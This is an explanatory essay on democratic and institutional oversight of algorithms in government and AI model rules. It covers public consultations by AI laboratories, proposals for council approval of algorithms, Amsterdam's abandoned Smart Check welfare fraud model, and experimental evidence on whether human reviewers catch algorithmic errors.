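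*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". The consensus score reduces this problem, because a statement needed strong support in both groups. But choosing only popular statements leaves out the disputed questions. The researchers also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict. Rahwan wanted the public to negotiate these trade-offs. For the welfare agency, the same process might produce rules in favour of catching fraud and protecting honest claimants, but no rule on how many honest people to investigate for each fraud caught.

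### OpenAI's consultations

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. It said the results were not meant to bind its decisions, at least for the time being. It then consulted people about its own rules, which it publishes as the Model Spec.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which opinions might differ, ranked four possible model responses to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

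The 80% figure is only approximate evidence that people supported the Spec. Participants never read the document, OpenAI chose the prompts, and the model that interpreted the Spec had already been trained on human preference data. OpenAI acknowledges the likely bias from that training and the Spec's ambiguity.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked the drafts against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed things the model missed, for example that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have read the responses of a much larger group.

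OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content, but declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences and put off a decision on erotica. OpenAI had a serious reason for caution about tailored content, since somebody could use the model for political persuasion on a mass scale. Participants had no reason to consider this danger because they judged one conversation at a time. People who had discussed the question together might have thought of it. OpenAI agrees that participants need more context and more time to deliberate, and it never asked them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

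### Whether laboratories have to listen

By 2026 OpenAI described public input as part of its work, but did not require it before changing its models' rules. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in ways to collect public feedback, including collective alignment. In its 2025 consultation, internal reviewers made the final decision, and OpenAI said it was less likely to accept public proposals about the Spec's highest-ranking rules. Anthropic has also used public input selectively. In 2024 it added a principle on respect for disability rights from the Collective Constitutional AI research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but it did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole.

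No major AI laboratory appears to have given a public process the power to decide its models' rules. Each of these companies chose whom to ask and what to ask about, and could ignore the answers. A welfare agency can also ignore a mini-public's advice, but a parliament could require it to adopt the recommended threshold or publish its reasons for refusing. A laboratory could promise to do the same for its own rules, but it could withdraw that promise unless a law or an enforceable contract prevented it.

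## Requiring democratic approval before an algorithm is used

A law can forbid a public agency to use an algorithm until an elected body or the public has approved it. Ben Green of the University of Michigan has proposed this for high-stakes government decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithmic decisions and concluded from research on reviewers that people mostly cannot provide it. He wants institutional oversight to replace human review as the main safeguard.

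### Why the agency should answer first

Green thinks human review also shifts blame to the wrong people. An agency with a human reviewer can praise the algorithm when things go well and blame the reviewer when they don't. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed a careless investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

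Even if Detroit's detectives had caught every false match, the police would still have been using the system almost exclusively to investigate Black suspects. Effective review might even have made this pattern harder to criticise.

### What the agency has to show

Under Green's proposal, the agency first writes a report justifying the use of an algorithm in the decision. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, however accurate the system is. He calls these limits "red lines". For other uses, the agency must establish in the report how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. By trustworthy he means that rigorous tests show its predictions are accurate and fair for the particular task, and that outsiders can examine its code, training data and development process. Decisions with higher stakes require stronger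 evidence.

| | Decision needs little judgement | Decision needs a lot of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or nearly so | People decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

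At the hypothetical welfare agency, finding duplicate claims needs little judgement, so a well-tested system could do it almost alone. Green thinks too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. Telling whether an unexplained deposit is fraud or a brother repaying a loan needs much more judgement, so a caseworker should decide. The agency would need evidence that the fraud score helps her.

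That evidence has to come from experiments in which people use the algorithm. Green suggests starting with laypeople, because such studies are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who will use it. Suppose caseworkers judge 1,000 old claims whose outcomes the agency already knows. They get 800 right without the algorithm's score and 830 right with it, while the algorithm alone gets 850 right. The score helps the caseworkers, but their review makes the algorithm's results worse, because they overrule it in more cases where it is right than where it is wrong. The agency could not then present the caseworkers as a safeguard against the algorithm's errors.

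The report must also include a plan for monitoring how staff use the algorithm after adoption, for instance by checking whether they overrule it more often for one racial group than another.

### Who approves, and what a refusal means

The agency then publishes the report and may not use the algorithm until the report has passed public review. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must report to the elected council on how they would use a surveillance technology, what effects it would have and how they would govern it. The council discusses the report at a public meeting and approves or rejects the plan.

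For American state and federal agencies, Green suggests something like the procedure for making regulations. The agency announces its plan, takes comments from the public, and explains how it addressed them in its final decision. Courts can check whether it did so. This is weaker than the Cambridge model because the agency still makes the final decision. A welfare agency could adopt a fraud score despite thousands of objections, as long as it answered them.

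If the reviewing body refuses, the agency can't go ahead by promising that a caseworker will look at each case. Green adds that the agency can still pursue other reforms after an algorithm is rejected. It could write a clearer claim form, for example. Ideally, the public would help choose which uses of algorithms to explore in the first place.

### Planning for overseers who fail

Councillors and auditors can also be incompetent, or have reasons to ignore problems. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) therefore proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may fail. Laux takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections and independent courts, for example, guard against abuse of power.

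Laux distinguishes the people who oversee an AI system from those who check the overseers, and derives six principles:

- **Justification:** Institutions must give reasons for using a system and show that its overseers are competent.
- **Periodical mandates:** Auditors should rotate, because a developer that chooses its own auditor can reward a lenient one with more work.
- **Collective decisions:** Several people should decide together, in case one has bad motives.
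- **Limited powers:** No oversight body should be without a competent rival or a check on its authority.
- **Accountability:** People harmed by poor oversight should be able to complain, appeal or sue.
- **Transparency:** The public should know how oversight works, how well overseers perform and whether their part is real.

These principles can conflict. A new auditor is harder to capture but knows less about the system. Groups can correct their members' mistakes or amplify them. The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match, but Laux doubts that two are enough to improve accuracy and would add a third if that is the aim.

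Laux largely supports Green's demand for evidence that oversight works, but thinks this demand suits some goals better than others. An agency can test safety by counting injuries, but to test fairness it first needs agreement on what is fair. A report full of figures may give the false impression that the agency has settled that question.

### What existing rules can stop

At the time of Green's survey, no policy required agencies to test people and algorithms together before use, and he found that policies generally did not require public approval. The main instruments in use differ in who can reject an algorithm.

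| Instrument | Who decides whether to use the system | What the rule can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | The department, sometimes with approval from above | A launch without a published assessment or any approval required |
| Public algorithm register | The agency | Nothing directly |
| Fundamental-rights assessment under the EU AI Act | The organisation that will use the system | First use without an assessment |
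| New York City's bias audit for hiring tools | The employer | Use of a tool that nobody has audited |
| Cambridge's surveillance ordinance | The elected city council | Any use the council rejects |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before they put an automated system into production. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers determine which safeguards the department needs, such as expert review or human involvement. Osler's *Government of Canada’s Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary of an earlier version of the directive, also lists approval by the department's most senior official or by the Treasury Board, a committee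 of ministers. Otherwise the department assesses its own plan, and a high score leads to more safeguards instead of a refusal.

The Canadian government has recognised part of this weakness. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the directive did not properly address whether automation was justified, the question Green would start with. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a list of unacceptable uses and a signed compliance report before launch. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

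Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and some private companies to assess how most kinds of high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must send the results to a supervisory authority but need not wait for its approval. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, this one now applies only from December 2027. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have a bias audit before they use AI to screen people, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool after a poor result.

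### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

Amsterdam used most of these safeguards on Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for investigation. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained the model and test results from the city. Their story, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), describes a city trying to avoid repeating earlier Dutch scandals. In one of them, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm, and resigned over it in 2021.

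In Amsterdam, caseworkers screened each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender or nationality. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports points out that over half of these training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applications.

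**The clients' council.** In autumn 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with valuable input on the design. The city removed age and other variables in response to the council's criticism, but the council still rejected the plan in March 2022. It thought only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, it also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, and the city went ahead.

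The city had to choose what to count as bias. In one set of results, the original model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, which looks unfair to the non-Dutch. But 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants, which looks unfair to the Dutch. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

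The first test used real applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. For cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. They did the reverse for cases that had not. This almost eliminated the difference between the two groups. However, it widened the gap between parents and other applicants on another measure, the chance that someone who had done nothing wrong would be flagged. In the city's internal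 tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start using the model on live applications. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city was informing the council instead of asking for its vote. In the pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 applications over a few months in 2023, although accounts differ on the exact dates. A human remained in the loop, since staff checked each flagged application before investigating it and another employee made the final decision.

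The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, while the chance that an investigation would uncover a problem barely changed. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversed bias was harder to explain. Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the city's evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but could not determine whether the model discriminated.

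In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped Smart Check because he could not rule out discrimination. The city council held a technical session on the model and agreed with his decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The council had abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) gives as the reason an evaluation that found the advisory system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check.

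If the Participation Council had held a veto, the project would have ended before the city tried the model on anyone whose income depended on the result. Green's procedure might not have stopped it. By early 2023 the city could show the elected council good results for accuracy and for bias by nationality, and many councillors might reasonably have approved the project. The clients' main objection, that the search itself was out of proportion to the problem, did not depend on those results.

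Rejecting Smart Check returned applications to caseworkers whose own bias the city had measured, so the process was still not fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this the hardest part of the decision to accept. A reviewing body that compares an algorithm with perfection will tend to keep the existing process, so it also needs figures on how well people do the job.

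### Can approval become a formality?

An agency can complete every required step without being willing to change its mind. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check, lists several impact assessments and describes the human review as meaningful. In September 2025 the entry marked the system as out of use but still included the claim that the model was fairer and more effective than staff. It did not explain why the city had stopped using the system.

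Timing also affects whether approval is meaningful. By the time Amsterdam's councillors heard about Smart Check, staff had worked on it for years, and a refusal would have wasted that work. An agency could ask for approval twice, first of the purpose, before much work has been done, and later of the finished system.

Data on how often reviewing bodies refuse would be useful, but nobody seems to have published any for surveillance ordinances, impact assessments or audits. In Amsterdam, three of the four bodies named in the journalists' account approved the project, and the one that refused could not stop it. Several American cities and states have banned or suspended police use of facial recognition or predictive policing, which shows that elected bodies can refuse. Green notes that such bans took determined local campaigns against resistance from agencies. But these laws applied to a whole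 type of technology, so they are weak evidence of how a council treats a routine request.

Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret. If a council approves every request, it may be careless, or agencies may have dropped their worst ideas because they expected a refusal. A useful record would therefore include the plans that agencies withdrew or changed.

### Do elected bodies know enough?

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns of a "translation gap" between AI systems in public administration and the elected bodies responsible for governing them. Amsterdam provides evidence both for and against this concern. The Participation Council had no special technical expertise, but it saw that age should not count against an applicant and asked whether the search justified the loss of privacy. IJmker's questions about what kinds of profiling are justified were also political,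 so data scientists have no special authority to answer them.

However, laypeople could not have found the model's biases by reading a list of 15 characteristics. They also needed to know what the city had not tested. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser who opposed the project, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. The journalists later found that the pilot had wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had not checked. A council therefore needs outside experts with access to the data. One way to provide this without exposing personal records is to have the experts design tests that the city runs on its own computers, as Lighthouse Reports did. This required some trust, because the city could have altered the results.

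Letting people complain after an algorithmic decision is unlikely to satisfy them. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic opposition to its use in welfare decisions. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups while a system is still in development.

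### What if the system changes after approval?

Developers retrain models, and staff change how they use them. Green cites evidence that judges' use of risk scores shifts over time. Canadian departments must update their assessment when a system's function or scope changes, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment after significant modifications. But such a rule might not have caught Amsterdam's problem, which appeared when the corrected model processed new applications.

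An approval could instead lapse after a fixed period, or when results pass a limit. A council might let the welfare agency use its system only while no group's share of wrongly flagged people is more than 20% higher than another's. Amsterdam's pilot would have failed this test, because the difference between women and men was 22%.

With few cases, though, a difference like that may be due to chance. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. A model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The council would have to decide how many cases to wait for, and while it waited, the agency would keep investigating people using a model that might be biased.

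## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Green's case for institutional oversight depends on the factual claim that people who review an algorithm's decisions mostly fail to catch its mistakes. Most experiments support it, but many of them tested members of the public on short online tasks. The best evidence against it comes from professionals at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, who often overrode wrong scores.

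### What oversight policies expect of people

Of the 41 policies that Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress the reviewer's discretion to depart from the machine's advice, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Restricting solely automated decisions invites token human approval, and discretion helps only if reviewers use it well. The policies that require meaningful input call for reviewers to be able to override the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that neither the ability to override a system nor an understanding of it has improved decisions in most studies, and that getting reviewers to weigh all the relevant information is very hard.

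One reason is automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. A caseworker makes an error of omission if she overlooks a forged payslip because the system gave the claim a low score. She makes an error of commission if she stops a payment on the system's advice even though the bank statement in front of her shows the deposit was a loan repayment. Some people do the opposite and ignore good advice after seeing the algorithm make a mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

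Green cites real-world examples of both tendencies. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges, by contrast, often reject advice to release defendants before trial. After Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in 2011, the score recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but judges released only about 35% on those terms, and the rate later fell. Green counts such overrides as harmful because they keep more people in jail. This is partly a value judgement, since a judge may have reasons that the score leaves out.

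He also sees a problem that training cannot fully solve. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one, yet agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this arrangement as one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983.

### Experiments with risk scores

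Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people online to predict whether defendants would commit a crime or miss their court date if released before trial. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw an algorithm's risk score. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew what each had done.

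In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who didn't see the algorithm's risk score wrongly expected trouble from 17.7% of the defendants who caused none. With the score, participants were wrong about 14.8% of these defendants, and the algorithm alone was wrong about 10.1%. Seeing the score made participants more accurate, but their changes to it made the final predictions worse than the score alone. More confident participants did worse on average. Participants also raised the risk above the algorithm's figure for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Green and Chen traced this difference to facts such as earlier arrests, which participants effectively counted twice because the algorithm had already taken them into account.

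*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports a larger experiment on whether a better procedure would help. Green and Chen gave 1,156 people the bail task and 732 people a similar task about whether borrowers would repay loans. They measured how much each procedure narrowed the accuracy gap between unaided people and the algorithm.

| What participants saw | Gap closed, bail | Gap closed, loans |
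|---|---|---|
| The score together with the case | 46% | 68% |
| The case first, then the score after making their own prediction | 60% | 82% |
| The score with the case, then the true outcome after each prediction | 1% | 33% |

Participants did best when they made a prediction before seeing the score, which also greatly reduced the racial difference in how they used it. They did worse when they were told the outcomes, apparently because seeing that each defendant either caused trouble or did not led them to predict risks of 0% or 100%. Explaining which facts had raised or lowered the score did not help. Whatever the procedure, participants could not tell how accurate the algorithm was.

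A score may also change what people try to achieve. In Green and Chen (2020), *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, 2,140 laypeople decided whom to detain or who should get a government loan for home improvements. The scores improved their predictions but also made them give more weight to risk. This reduced government lending by 8.3% and increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. A caseworker who sees a fraud score on every file might likewise come to care more about fraud and less about how stopping a payment affects a family, without any change in the agency's policy.

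Such effects also occur among professionals. *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* reports an experiment with 340 judges in which seeing a risk score made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. Green and Chen note that this experiment cannot show whether the judges gave risk more weight or only changed their estimates of it.

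The experiments with laypeople leave out professional experience and, more importantly, the chance to gather new information. Participants in the bail task saw the five facts that the algorithm used, plus the defendant's race and gender. They had no other information and could not ask anyone for more. A caseworker who can phone a claimant about a deposit may learn something that was not available to the algorithm, and these experiments do not measure how often that happens.

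### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results are spread. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

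The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. In one set of experiments on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

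Human review works best where an agency has the least reason to use an algorithm, which limits its value as a safeguard. The pooled experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved a great deal since. If people have not improved at the same pace, review probably now lowers accuracy in more tasks than it did then.

However, these results are averages, and a reviewer who lowers average performance may still prevent a rare disaster. Vaccaro and colleagues also found very large differences between experiments, and warn that the tasks researchers choose may not resemble how organisations use AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned particular parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but three experiments were too few to rule out chance.

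### Can reviewers prevent discrimination?

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced bias based on gender but not on nationality.

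In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, while the EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission unit that ran the study, wrote that participants "largely ignored" it. Both descriptions can be accurate if each decision was a choice between two candidates, because someone who ignored the advice would still match it about half the time. By January 2025, the EU Policy Lab had concluded that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

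It is unsurprising that participants did not notice the bias, because a reviewer may have a plausible reason each time they reject a foreign applicant on the system's advice. Changing the system reduced gender bias, which supports Green's view that an agency should correct the algorithm before relying on reviewers. But the nationality bias that remained under the fair system shows that a better algorithm does not remove reviewers' own prejudices.

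### The call screeners of Allegheny County

A computer fault in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, created a test of human review that no researcher could ethically have arranged. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records. The tool marked the riskiest cases "mandatory", which meant screeners could skip an investigation only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because the tool had been reading some records as zero.

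De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Staff had not ignored the tool. Investigations of the cases that a correct score would have marked as mandatory rose from 58% to 71% after it arrived. But staff did not follow it blindly either:

- They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake.
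- Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others.
- When a case should have been mandatory, they were about equally likely to investigate it however low the displayed score was.

The later visits to families suggest that the screeners had good reasons. Among the investigated cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, but to only 15% of the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no sign that staff were more willing to override the tool for white families or for those in richer neighbourhoods.

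This is strong evidence that reviewers can catch cases that an algorithm underrates. It is weaker evidence that they catch false alarms, which matter most at the welfare agency. The screeners still investigated more than half of the cases mistakenly marked as mandatory. Except at the highest scores, they did not clearly treat overrated cases differently from correctly scored ones. A score is "wrong" here if the one displayed differed from what the tool should have calculated. If the correct calculation was a poor guide to a child's danger, the study would not show whether staff noticed.

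The fault was also unusually easy to detect because the tool had lost information that the screeners could still see in the county's records. If an algorithm reads every record correctly but gives some of them too much weight, reviewers can't find the error by comparing its inputs with the records.

### Dutch childcare benefits

*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes the model that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to pick out risky applications for childcare benefit. The risk score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official had to review the highest-scoring applications by hand but received no information about why the model had chosen them. The official therefore could not tell whether a parent had a high score because of a doubtful invoice or partly because the parent was not a Dutch citizen.

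Better reviews would have prevented only part of the scandal that brought down the Dutch government. The tax authority demanded a full year's benefit back for small mistakes such as a missing signature, and the highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. A careful reviewer who found such a mistake would have applied the rule correctly and still ruined a family. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents in investigations they had started without the model. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. A reviewer checking single files had no power to correct the rules or the people who defended them.

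### Targets in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved wide use of the system, they said, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. According to the officers, reviewers then often spent around 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

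If this account is right, a human was in the loop but could catch only one kind of mistake. The check would have stopped an attack on a woman the system had wrongly identified, but not on a man who shared a fighter's name or had acquired a fighter's old phone. At the error rate the officers described, 37,000 names would include about 3,700 mistakes.

The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the system is a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it complies with international law and the army's own rules. Analysts may have broken this requirement under pressure, so part of the dispute could be about whether practice matched orders. But the two sides also disagree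 about what the system does, and outsiders cannot settle this without records of how it produced names and how long reviewers spent on them.

### What reviewers need

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several advantages explain much of the Allegheny screeners' success. The screeners had independent information because they heard the original call and could look up the family's records. By contrast, the Dutch officials did not know why the model had flagged a parent, and participants in the bail experiments had almost no information beyond what the algorithm used.

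The screeners also had time to use that information. Earlier research found that people rely too much on automated advice when they are under time pressure or the task is complex. A heavy workload leaves less time for each case even if nobody sets a limit, because a caseworker with 60 files to finish by the evening cannot phone 60 claimants. The officers described both problems in Gaza, with dozens of checks a day at 20 seconds each.

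The power to refuse is necessary but does not guarantee good decisions. The screeners used it in about a third of the cases marked as mandatory, even though they had to persuade a supervisor. Judges in Kentucky were completely free to depart from the score, and Green thinks they used that freedom badly. Having to answer to other people for a decision can reduce automation bias, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. It may also make a judge more reluctant to release anybody, because the public is more likely to hear about a crime by a released defendant than about a harmless person in jail.

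Skill may be the hardest of these advantages to preserve. The Allegheny screeners had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether people hired later would do as well, and automation can cause skills to decline. An agency that gets good results from its reviewers at first might therefore get worse ones over the years. To keep staff in practice, it could have them decide some claims without a score.

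Nobody has established how much each condition contributes. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred the conditions from the data and from conversations with county staff, and could not vary them one at a time.

### Review compared with a stricter threshold

Even if reviewers catch some errors, an agency may avoid more by changing the rule. Suppose a second welfare agency's system flags 5,000 claims, 1,000 fraudulent and 4,000 honest. Reviewers clear 20% of the honest claims and, by mistake, 10% of the fraudulent ones, which leaves 3,200 honest and 900 fraudulent claims flagged. A stricter threshold without review would flag only 1,200 honest claims and 800 fraudulent ones.

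| Arrangement | Honest people still flagged | Frauds still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, no review | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Original threshold, reviewers clear 20% of wrong flags | 3,200 | 900 |
| Stricter threshold, no review | 1,200 | 800 |
| Original threshold, reviewers clear 70% of wrong flags | 1,200 | 900 |
| Original threshold, reviewers clear 80% of wrong flags | 800 | 900 |
| Stricter threshold, reviewers clear 20% of wrong flags | 960 | 720 |

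The weak reviewers catch 100 more frauds than the stricter threshold does, but they leave 2,000 more honest people under suspicion, or 20 for each extra fraud caught. They would have to clear 70% of the wrong flags to protect as many honest people as the threshold does. If they clear 80%, and still clear only 10% of the right flags, review catches more frauds than the threshold and leaves fewer honest people under suspicion. But if they reach 80% by being more lenient with everyone, and clear 30% of the right flags as a result, they will catch 700 frauds, fewer than the threshold would.

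For comparison, the Allegheny screeners declined to investigate 43% of the cases that the tool had mistakenly marked as mandatory. This figure does not apply directly to fraud. Missing a child in danger is much worse than missing a false claim, so the screeners had good reason to be cautious. But the figure suggests that 70% is a demanding target even for trained staff with good information.

The agency can also combine the two methods. The stricter threshold reduces the number of files from 5,000 to 2,000, so the same staff could spend two and a half times as long on each. If the extra time let them phone claimants, they might clear far more than 20% of the wrong flags. They could also catch errors that no threshold removes. Raising the threshold drops the flagged claims with the lowest scores, but a claimant whose income a clerk typed with an extra zero may have a score of 0.99.

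### Testing a particular system

To judge whether its reviewers are useful, an agency needs to know what share of wrong flags they clear and what share of correct flags they clear. Their overall rate of disagreement with the system is not enough, because reviewers who cleared every fifth flagged file without reading it would disagree 20% of the time.

An agency can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting files with known answers among the ordinary ones, without telling reviewers which they are, and removing them before anybody acts on the decisions. The planted errors should include the kinds the agency fears most, such as missing records, innocent deposits and mistyped sums. Reviewers should have their usual workload, because people who have an hour for a test file may have only ninety seconds for a file on a normal day. A hundred planted errors would be enough to distinguish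 reviewers who catch 20% from those who catch 70%, but too few to distinguish rates that are close together. If reviewers caught 70 of the hundred, their true rate could easily be anywhere from about 60% to 78%.

The agency should also investigate random samples of real claims, both those that reviewers cleared and those the system never flagged, because otherwise it learns the truth only about people it already suspected. To find discrimination, it has to compare error rates between groups over many decisions, with and without the reviewers.

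Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine have called on the EU to require tests of human oversight. In their experiment, people did not learn to disregard bad advice even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The researchers accept that oversight sometimes succeeds, for instance when people take over from a self-driving car in danger. This is a good reason to test oversight in each system instead of assuming that it will work or fail.

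An army could similarly plant false targets in an exercise and measure how many its analysts reject when given 20 seconds or 20 minutes. The results of real attacks are much harder to check, because an army may never find out whether a man it killed was a fighter, while a welfare agency can usually find out later where a deposit came from.

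## Whether public input gives a rule authority

A welfare agency can test its reviewers to learn how many honest people it will investigate by mistake, but testing can't establish how many it has a right to investigate. Supporters of public input would ask the people affected this question. They claim that doing so produces better rules, makes people more willing to accept them, and gives people a duty to obey them.

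### Better rules, accepted rules and rules with authority

A fraud threshold is better if it achieves more of its purpose with less harm, such as by catching the same number of frauds while flagging fewer honest people. People accept it if they think it is fair, or at least comply without much protest. It has authority if the people under it ought to comply because the right people set it in the right way, even though those under it would have chosen differently.

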